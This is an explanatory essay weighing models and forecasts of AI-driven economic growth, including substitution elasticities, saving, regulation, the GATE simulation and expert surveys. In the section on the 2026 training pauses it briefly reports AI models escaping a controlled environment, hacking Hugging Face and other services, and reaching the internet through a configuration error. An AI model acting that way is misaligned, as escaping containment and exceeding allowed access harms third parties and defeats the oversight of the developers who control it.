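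In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree with the optimists that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their preferred baseline is 4% to 5%, about twice the historical rate.

The order of tasks within a job also affects the pace of automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI tends to perform several steps in a row, and that jobs use AI less when the steps suited to it are far apart. This is probably because someone has to check the work and pass it on at each break. A few human steps in the middle of a process can therefore prevent AI from being used for steps it could already do. When AI learns to do one of those human steps, it may take over a whole chain at once, so automation could be slow for years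 and then speed up.

### How weak are the links?

Nobody has measured σ directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. When machines become cheaper, firms buy more of them for tasks that machines already do and also give machines new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the first, so σ should be lower. A review by Gechert and colleagues (2022) finds an average elasticity of 0.3, and two other recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite American estimates as high as 0.87. As upper limits, these figures are compatible with a σ of 0.3, but they do not rule out 0.6. At that value, unlimited automation of remote work would raise GDP by 84% even if nobody changed jobs.

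Jones and Tonetti also point to the falling share of income that goes to computers, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% more recently. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If σ were 0.3 and computers always did the same tasks, every halving of their price relative to other prices would have cut their share by nearly 40%. That relative price has halved many times since 2000, yet the share has fallen by only about 30%. Either new uses for computers made up for most of the expected fall or σ is much closer to one, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

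Past estimates of how easily AI can replace workers may also be too optimistic about later stages of automation. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study of computer vision published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, treats training an AI system as a fixed cost, which large firms can spread over more work. It projects that by 2035 automation will reach 23% of firms, which account for 60% of employment. As automation spreads in its model, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above one to below one. Early success in replacing workers would then be a poor guide to how easily AI could replace the rest.

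Over several decades, however, people can reorganise work so that they need less of a scarce task. Shop assistants once fetched every item from behind a counter. Self-service reduced the need for assistants without automating their work, by letting customers pick up the goods themselves. Studies that compare firms or years would mostly miss such changes, so the long-run σ may be higher than they suggest.

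None of these estimates comes from an economy in which machines could do every task. In such an economy, doubling the number of machines would double output whatever the value of σ, so Bayesian Investor is right that σ would no longer be a reason for human labour to limit growth. σ would still matter if machines improved slowly at some tasks, or if some tasks needed a scarce resource such as energy. Past values of σ can help estimate how much the remaining human tasks would hold back the economy, but not how many will remain.

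### When compute can do all essential work

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that compute can replace people at any task if there is enough of it, so no task would still need them. He then asks which tasks an economy needs to keep growing. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), Restrepo defines a task as bottleneck work if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task also grows without limit, or when an additional unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Producing energy is a likely example. Restrepo calls all other work supplementary. Live theatre may be supplementary, since people would miss it but the economy could grow without it.

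In Restrepo's model, a growing economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because that work becomes valuable enough to justify using almost any amount of compute. People may keep some supplementary jobs. Output becomes proportional to compute and labour. Since only compute keeps expanding, the economy ends up growing at the same rate as compute, and its growth accelerates only if compute growth does.

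Wages in this economy approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. At Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 prices, that would be about $12,500 a year for a full-time worker, if software used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, even if total wages do not fall, because the amount of compute keeps growing while the number of people does not.

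Bara objects that physical tasks may need far more computing than mental ones. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are often harder for machines than tasks people find hard, such as mathematics. Bara estimates that language models need 10^11 to 10^13 operations for reasoning tasks, and that robots doing delicate work need 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. If compute stops growing before there is enough to automate an essential physical task, people keep doing that task and earning part of total income.

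Bara illustrates this with an economy in which machines can take over mental work after 11.5 years but physical work only after 92. These dates mean little because the example has only about 500,000 full-time workers and starts with 10^22 operations a year, while the estimate of world AI capacity he cites is 10^22 a second. Correcting the unit alone would shorten the 92 years to about six, but using the world's workforce would add more than four decades. The example also assumes that compute grows by only 22% a year, although it has recently more than tripled each year.

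The outcome is different if machines can never do some essential physical task. Bara calculates it for an elasticity of substitution of one between physical and mental work. If physical work has a weight of one half, compute that grows by 56% a year would still add about 25% a year to output, and workers would keep half of all income. With an elasticity of 0.3, workers' share would rise towards 100%, and growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at physical work, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulation with permanent weak links.

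Every physical task seems possible for machines at some cost. The human brain controls a body well enough to do all of these tasks, using the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second by Carlsmith's estimate. If robots now need a thousand times as many, better software could probably reduce the number. Moravec's paradox is therefore a good reason to expect physical work to be automated later than office work, but it gives little reason to think physical work will never be automated.

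A compute loop also doesn't need every task on Jones and Tonetti's list. Making chips doesn't involve running a kindergarten or playing professional football, so the loop could close while people still did those jobs. Computing capacity could then multiply even though slow-growing services held back GDP, much as in Trammell and Korinek's half-closed economy. Rewiring an old building matters more to the loop, because every new fab and data centre requires similar work. The human tasks that matter most for the growth of compute are those on building sites, in mines and in chip factories.

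## Saving, demand and regulation

Even if machines could do all the work in the compute loop, people would still decide how much to save, what to buy and what to allow. The growth estimates for AI workers were based on a fixed saving rate of 20% of output, regardless of what people expect of the future.

### Why people who expect to be rich may save less

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and a good reason to borrow. To persuade such people to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest. Economists describe this with a simple rule:

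r = ρ + θg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is the extra return people want for waiting a year. The parameter θ measures how quickly an additional dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone who consumes twice as much values an additional dollar half as much if θ is 1, and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set ρ at 1% and θ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then implies an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Economists usually choose values of θ from about 0.5 to 5, so 30% growth could imply an interest rate anywhere from 16% to 151%.

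Some evidence supports the rule at ordinary growth rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues conclude that interest rates can help forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". This matters because the rule depends on how much people will value an additional dollar, and growth does not always reduce that value. People may value money as much as before if AI brings new goods they badly want, or if they care mainly about keeping up with neighbours who are also getting richer.

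Uncertainty also weakens the effect, because people save in case they don't benefit from the boom. With θ at 1 and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points around expected growth of 30%, the rate would be 26.5% instead of 31%.

High interest rates would hinder the loop most before the boom begins, when people already expect to be rich but machines do not yet earn much. By raising interest rates, expectations of fast growth could therefore delay the investment that is supposed to produce that growth. If hardware lasts six years, recovering the cost of American AI investment would take about $3.25 trillion a year at a 31% return, nearly twice the $1.7 trillion needed at 10%.

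### Why saving could rise instead

Once machines can replace workers, investment earns much more. In Erdil and Besiroglu's economy, each dollar of equipment produces $1.51 a year, all of which goes to the owners. Rearranged as g = (r − ρ)/θ, the rule gives the growth that savers would choose at a given return. The table shows this growth for Erdil and Besiroglu's economy and for one in which every AI worker needs as much equipment as an American worker, assuming that 5% of equipment wears out each year.

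| θ | Little equipment: growth | Saving rate | American equipment: growth | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145% | 99% | 21% | 96% |
| 2 | 73% | 51% | 11% | 57% |
| 5 | 29% | 23% | 4% | 34% |

No country has saved 96% of its output, so the top row is best taken as a sign that the rule breaks down at such high returns. But even if θ is 5, people in both economies save more than 20%, so a lack of saving seems unlikely to stop a loop already earning high returns.

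Trammell and Korinek prove a related result for machines that keep improving. The return on capital then rises every year, and by the rearranged rule consumption growth must rise with it. Saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent this unless θ increases without limit, which would mean that people eventually have almost no use for more consumption.

Saving also depends on who receives the income. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live on wages save less than people who live on capital. Suppose wage earners save 5% of their income and owners save 40%. If wages make up 60% of income, the economy saves 19%. If automation cuts the wage share to 5%, it saves 38%. Taxes could reverse part of this increase. If governments took a third of the owners' income and gave it to households that save 5%, the economy would save 27%. Owners may also choose to save little. In some of the models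 that Trammell and Korinek review, retired people own most of the capital and want to spend it.

People may also save to secure a share of the machines. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that will control AI labour in proportion to their wealth. Each household saves more to increase its share, but because they all do so, none gets ahead. This competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. The paper acknowledges that its most extreme saving rates probably overstate what real people would do. Still, it shows that interest rates could rise without people saving less.

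### Who buys the output

All output is somebody's income. When wages fall, the money goes to the owners of the machines, and if they spend it on more machines, that spending is also demand. So an economy without wages would not necessarily run out of customers, which is a common worry because machines don't buy things.

Demand falls short when people want to save but firms do not want to invest. In the example above, automation reduces consumption from 81% of income to 62%, so investment has to double to fill the gap. If firms held back because they doubted anyone would buy their products, factories would stand idle and the economy would go into recession. Central banks usually respond by cutting interest rates, and in a boom with rates of 10% or more they would have plenty of room to do so. In 2026 the AI industry has the opposite problem, a shortage of supply, but that could change quickly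 if investors lost confidence.

A loop that mostly produces its own inputs can keep running without consumers. In the example based on von Neumann's model, compute and power grow by 43% each period, and nobody consumes any of the output. If the owners consumed half the surplus, growth would fall to 21%.

Compute will keep being used to make more compute only if someone wants it to be. Investors buy chips to sell what the chips produce, and a chain of firms that sell only to each other is worth little to its owners unless they can eventually get something else out of it. The final customer could be a household, but it could also be a government that wants military power. Erdil and Besiroglu add that AI systems might one day own property and buy things for themselves. So compute could keep growing long after most households had stopped buying more, if those who controlled it had other uses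 for it.

### Goods that people want other people to make

Rich consumers may also want different things, including some that, by definition, machines cannot supply. Computers have long played better chess than people, but spectators still pay to watch human champions. Korinek, in his review with Trammell, expects that people may remain in demand for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and to oversee AI. Trammell and Korinek also note that total spending on horses and sailboats has never approached zero, although engines replaced both for most purposes.

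If this preference covers enough of the economy, it limits growth in the same way as tasks that machines cannot do. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the limit is very high. They think it realistic that people would insist on human work for 5% to 10% of tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 0.7. Unlimited automation of everything else would then multiply output by a factor of 3,200 to 36,000.

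These figures are too high if the 5% to 10% refers to all tasks in the economy, because the calculation starts with people doing every task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do 81% of tasks, which would mean that much of the gain has already happened. The last two columns start from that estimate, with wages at 60% of income.

| Tasks reserved for people | σ | Erdil and Besiroglu's multiple | Multiple starting from 81% automation | Years of growth at 30% |
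|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 36,000 | 380 | 23 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 3,200 | 34 | 13 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 89 | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 32 | 3 | 5 |

Even the lower multiples allow several years of explosive growth, so a weaker form of the reply still holds. Preferences also depend on price. Many people who say they prefer a human teacher or waiter might accept a machine at a tenth of the price.

Erdil and Besiroglu think a preference for goods made by people is very unlikely to block explosive growth. That preference matters even less in an economy that turns compute into more compute, because hardly anyone cares whether a person or a robot made an electrical transformer.

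### What regulation would have to achieve

Laws can reserve tasks for people regardless of what customers prefer, for instance by requiring human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu note that governments could also slow AI's effect on the economy by restricting large training runs, or by interpreting copyright so strictly that developers could not use much of their data. They find the case that regulation could be effective stronger than it was a decade earlier, because advanced AI now depends on huge amounts of computing hardware, which is hard to hide.

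However, such rules would have to last for decades and cover nearly the whole world to keep growth near its historical rate. Suppose a country with a tenth of world output allows full automation and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world forbids it and grows by 3%. That country would produce half of the world's output after a little more than nine years. The other governments would see it get rich, and probably build up its armed forces, so they would have strong reasons to drop their own rules.

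Rules on AI training would also become harder to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. If that continued for ten years and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost between about $2,000 and $100,000. Enforcement would then require close surveillance of ordinary computers.

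Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI regulation to Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth.

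Their argument is stronger for training than for a whole compute loop. Training a model may become cheap, but a loop that doubles its hardware every two or three years needs more and more fabs, power lines and data centres, which can't be smuggled. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, so a few governments could also deny them to a country that refused to follow the rules, but only until someone else learned to build them.

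Developers may also slow down without a law requiring it. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if an AI system is so unreliable that using it loses money, slowing down is in the developer's own interest and requires no coordination.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* says that smaller runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

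OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei says no security incident caused it. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier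 models. The company's smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day despite the delay, although a single day's price is weak evidence of what a much longer pause would cost.

Developers can interrupt their work, and states can interrupt it too, as Texas did when it paused grid approvals for data centres. But short interruptions hardly affect long-run growth. If an economy growing by 30% a year stopped growing for six weeks, it would end up about 3% smaller than otherwise and then grow as fast as before. To reduce its average growth to 3%, it would have to stop growing for nine tenths of every year. The largest investors also spent far more on compute than a year earlier, despite the pauses in training.

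A permanent rule could do more. Global News reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next ones, and that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Such a wait sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, and it slows the loop proportionally more when the cycle is shorter. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait by about half. If automated research cut the cycle to one month, a 90-day wait would make it four times as long.

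Amodei wants the law to go further and block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. But he calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, American companies could hold back for about a year at most before Chinese companies that kept going caught up, so holding growth down for decades would take an agreement that includes China. A report from an AI laboratory, summarised by Fudan University, argues that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by laboratories in several countries.

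## What simulations and expert forecasts predict

The obstacles to a compute loop affect one another. If chips are scarce, automation slows and output grows more slowly, which leaves less money for chips. But if people expect automation to be profitable, they may invest enough to make chips less scarce. *GATE* (2025), a model that Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues built at Epoch AI, calculates many of these effects together. It covers the world economy from 2025 onwards, and anyone can change its assumptions on a website and see the new results.

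### From investment to automation and back

Each year, the economy in GATE divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on chips and software. At the start, output is $110 trillion a year and spending on computing hardware is $200 billion. One dollar buys hardware that performs 10^18 operations a year, and 30% of the hardware wears out each year.

That price holds only for small purchases. Rapid expansion costs more because fabs and their suppliers cannot keep up. If an economy adds x times its existing stock of compute in a year, the average cost, as a multiple of the list price, is

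((ax + 1)^χ − 1) / (χax)

Here a is roughly the number of years the supply chain needs to expand comfortably, and χ determines how steeply costs rise. By default, a is 2 and χ is 4. The table also shows the website's lowest and highest suggested values.

| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Lowest (a = 1, χ = 3) | Default | Highest (a = 4, χ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times list price | 3.8 | 24 |
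| 100% | 2.3 | 10 | 156 |
| 200% | 4.3 | 39 | 1,476 |

For comparison, doubling the stock of ordinary capital within a year costs only 1.5 times the normal price. The default for compute seems too strict for recent years. At computing capacity's recent growth of 3.3-fold a year, the formula gives a cost of about 53 times the list price, but buyers have paid far less. Chip makers may have avoided such costs by giving AI a larger share of their existing capacity.

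Research makes compute cheaper through better chip designs, which improve only new hardware, and better software, which makes every existing chip more useful. GATE models this progress with the same kind of equation as Jones's semi-endogenous model, but the input is research spending instead of the number of researchers. In GATE, raising research spending by 10% a year improves chips by about 18% a year and software by about 4% in the long run, until both approach fixed limits. The limit for chips is 100,000 times today's performance per dollar.

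Compute is then used both to train AI and to run it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Once the largest training run passes a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. For example, if full automation takes 100,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a fifth of the tasks that remained at the threshold. Longer running time can partly replace training. By default, running a model 100 times as long on a task has the same effect as ten times as much training.

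The remaining compute runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can do. Each worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task, a figure based on software that reads printed characters, and 10^24 for the hardest. At the starting price, the hardware for one worker costs a tenth of a cent for the easiest task, $32 for the middle one and $1 million for the hardest, if the model has had enough training. Most digital workers are therefore almost free as soon as they become possible. In Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier model, every AI worker cost $15,000.

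People and digital workers together perform an amount T of work, which combines with ordinary capital to produce output:

Y = A T^0.65 K^0.35

In GATE, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61, and people whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks at once. Higher output pays for more chips and research, which raise output further. An imaginary planner who knows how automation will unfold chooses the investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, so the saving rate is not fixed.

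In the GATE model, A, the general level of technology, stays constant. AI therefore speeds up growth by adding workers, and once it can do every task, the growth rate levels off as in the AK model. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that this may make the results too conservative. Letting AI improve A would often produce hyperbolic growth, which the method used to solve the model can't easily handle.

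### GATE's results and their first test

Under the default settings, the simulated world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, but that growth above 30% requires AI to automate roughly 50% to 70% of them. They had expected weak links to slow growth much more.

GATE starts with only about 10% of tasks automated, so reaching 30% means taking over 22% of the work that people still do. Jones and Tonetti consider 81% of tasks already automated, but they count tasks that existed in 1950. If machines did all automated tasks in unlimited amounts, and ordinary capital kept up, going from 10% to 30% would raise output by 89%. Spread over three years, that is growth of 24% a year. With a σ of 0.3, annual growth would be 13%.

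GATE's σ of 0.61 may be too high, because it comes from estimates for the aggregate economy, which Jones and Tonetti treat only as upper limits for σ between tasks. Potlogea and Ho find that growth usually still accelerates greatly when substitution is much more limited. The calculation above is consistent with their finding, since 13% would still be extraordinary.

They also tested three other brakes on growth: developers receive little of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks never move to others. With all three in place, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

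GATE's investment figures are harder to defend. The model's planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 60 times what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft invested that year. It would have done so even though adjustment costs are so steep that, during a rapid expansion, spending sixteen times as much buys only about twice as much new compute. The spending is worthwhile in the model because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let machines do much of their work. Uncertainty and weaker research incentives reduce initial AI investment from 24% of world output to 15%, which is still far above the real figure.

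Potlogea and Ho don't know exactly what explains the gap. Investors may fear regulation or high taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap, or see something that GATE gets wrong. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world is probably investing too little in AI. But the gap is also evidence against GATE's timing, because investors would lose a great deal by ignoring returns as large and certain as those in the model. Spending has since risen quickly, but the four companies' planned investment for 2026 is still only 3% of $25 trillion.

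The 23% forecast for 2027 depends on that missing investment, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin put its probability at around one in a thousand in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast about the model. When Epoch AI launched GATE in March 2025, it warned against reading the results as precise predictions. Epoch AI also says in the documentation that the results are not its own forecasts and that the calculation can go wrong for some settings.

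Benzell and Fradkin mainly object that GATE simply assumes the relation between compute and automation. They also doubt that a single elasticity can describe every pair of tasks. Software now transcribes their podcast, but they would probably have had no transcripts otherwise, so automating this task saved very little labour. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, has a similar concern. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable and later replace them, so σ could change as AI improves. He thinks many of the model's qualitative results may not hold if σ changes in this way.

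Other omissions affect the speed of automation more directly. Epoch AI concedes that GATE lets software replace people in physical work without any robots. *On not feeling the AGI* criticises GATE for leaving out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which may matter most if AI doesn't take off quickly. But some AI researchers told Epoch AI that the model underestimates how fast AI could improve its own software. GATE is most useful for showing that fairly weak substitution is compatible with very fast growth, though it offers little evidence about when that growth would begin.

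### The odds of explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) estimated a probability of at least 10% that advanced AI would cause explosive growth before 2100. He also saw at least a 25% chance that growth would slow so much by then that the world economy doubled only about every 50 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is about 50%, but it is conditional on AI becoming able to replace human labour broadly. The two figures may therefore be closer than they seem. Davidson discussed two estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2100, his colleague Ajeya Cotra's 80% and his own earlier 20%. Multiplying each by Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% gives an overall probability of 40% or 10%. This treats human-level AI and AI that broadly replaces labour as the same thing, which is only roughly right.

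These probabilities are judgements based on many of the earlier arguments about research, weak links and resources, so they are not independent evidence. Working on GATE made Potlogea and Ho more inclined to think that explosive growth could happen in more scenarios than they had expected. They did not publish new odds, but they argue that nobody should put the probability of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%.

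### What economists expect

At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* gives the total as about 0.7 points over a decade. His method adds up savings on individual tasks. For example, if AI cut the cost of some tasks by 20%, and those tasks made up 3.5% of GDP, productivity would rise by 0.7%. His estimate is low because he thinks most tasks AI can help with are of little value or are ones AI can't yet do reliably.

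A similar approach gives higher figures under other assumptions. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from estimates of what GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, could do with the help of other software. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how widely firms adopt AI and how much automation is profitable. Aghion and Bunel expect the gain to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of ideas. These methods take the list of tasks AI can do as an input, so they suit AI with a known and limited set of uses but can't show what would happen if AI became able to do most work.

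Karger and colleagues asked about that possibility directly. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction, and 401 members of the public, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Everyone made forecasts for the American economy, both overall and for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

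| AI progress by 2030 | Office work and research | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Unloads dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days | Does dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere |
| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance programmers and cuts years of research to months or days | Helps in any home or factory |

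In each scenario, AI counts as having a capability only if it is as cheap and reliable as people. Respondents judged for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it.

The economists put the probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, including 14% for rapid progress. Yet the median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year in every group. That is only slightly more than the 2.0% that government and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run and the 1.7% they expect in the long run. Respondents pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the long time that earlier technologies took to affect the economy.

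If progress is rapid, the economists expect growth of 3.5% by 2050, and experts as a whole expect about 4%. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and they attribute about half of that decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. They expect the wealthiest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% for 25 years would make the economy 27% larger, a big change but far from explosive growth.

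Knowing that AI will progress rapidly would thus raise the economists' growth forecast by only about one percentage point. In their statistical analysis, Karger and colleagues likewise found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, less because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

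The survey also found much more uncertainty about growth under rapid progress than about growth overall, so there is a wide range around the median. Some economists' models predict far larger changes. In one that Anton Korinek published in 2024, productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can do nearly all work, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

Economists may be growing more open to large effects, although the clearest sign is about jobs, not growth. According to a press report from the spring quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most economists still saw little disruption of the job market but had begun to take the possibility seriously.

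### Why the forecasts differ

The next table puts the main models and forecasts side by side. A dash means that the forecast doesn't specify the item.

| Model or forecast | Horizon | σ | Speed of automation | Is research automated? | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 10 years | – | Few tasks | No | 0.07 points extra |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | – | Tasks within GPT-4's reach | No | 0.5–1.3 points extra |
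| Surveyed economists, overall | Medium and long run | – | – | – | 2.5% |
| Surveyed economists, rapid AI progress | 2050 | – | AI can do most tasks by 2030, adoption may lag | Largely | 3.5% |
| Moll and Imas | 10–15 years | – | – | – | 4–5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | 2075 | 0.3 | As in private business since 1950 | Gradually | 2.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | 2040 | 0.3 | As in the computer industry | Gradually | Nearly 10% |
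| GATE with three brakes | When AI can do 40% of tasks | 0.61 | Depends on training compute | Only chips and software improve | 12% |
| GATE, default | 2027 | 0.61 | Depends on training compute | Only chips and software improve | 23% |
| Davidson and colleagues' simulation | 6 years | 1 | 5% of work outside software research | All software research | Rises to infinity |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | By 2100 | – | AI can broadly replace people | – | 50% chance of 30% or more |
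| Davidson | By 2100 | – | – | – | At least 10% chance of more than 30% |

σ explains part of the difference, but the speed of automation explains more. Suppose that machines take over half of the work people do now, in unlimited amounts, while people move to the other half and capital keeps up. The average growth of output per person then depends on how long this takes:

| Time to automate half of today's human work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
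|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22% | 42% |
| 10 years | 10% | 19% |
| 25 years | 4% | 7% |
| 50 years | 2% | 4% |

Replacing Jones and Tonetti's value of σ with GATE's roughly doubles growth. Automating the same work in five years instead of fifty raises growth more than tenfold. Automated research matters mostly because it can speed up automation further and keep growth rising afterwards.

In the same model, the surveyed economists' growth forecasts imply that firms will adopt AI slowly. With a σ of 0.3 and a constant number of workers, growth of 3.5% means that machines take over about 2.5% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with the historical 1.7%. If that pace lasted from 2030 to 2050, people would still do three fifths of the work they did in 2030, even though AI could have done most of it since 2030 at no greater cost. With a σ of 0.61, they would still do more than three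 fifths.

Laws, customers' preferences and the time needed to build robots could explain some of this delay. Twenty years still seems long for firms that could save money by switching, so 3.5% looks low if AI does become that capable by 2030. The delay in GATE is too short, because firms can use digital workers as soon as compute allows, without spending time reorganising work or building robots.
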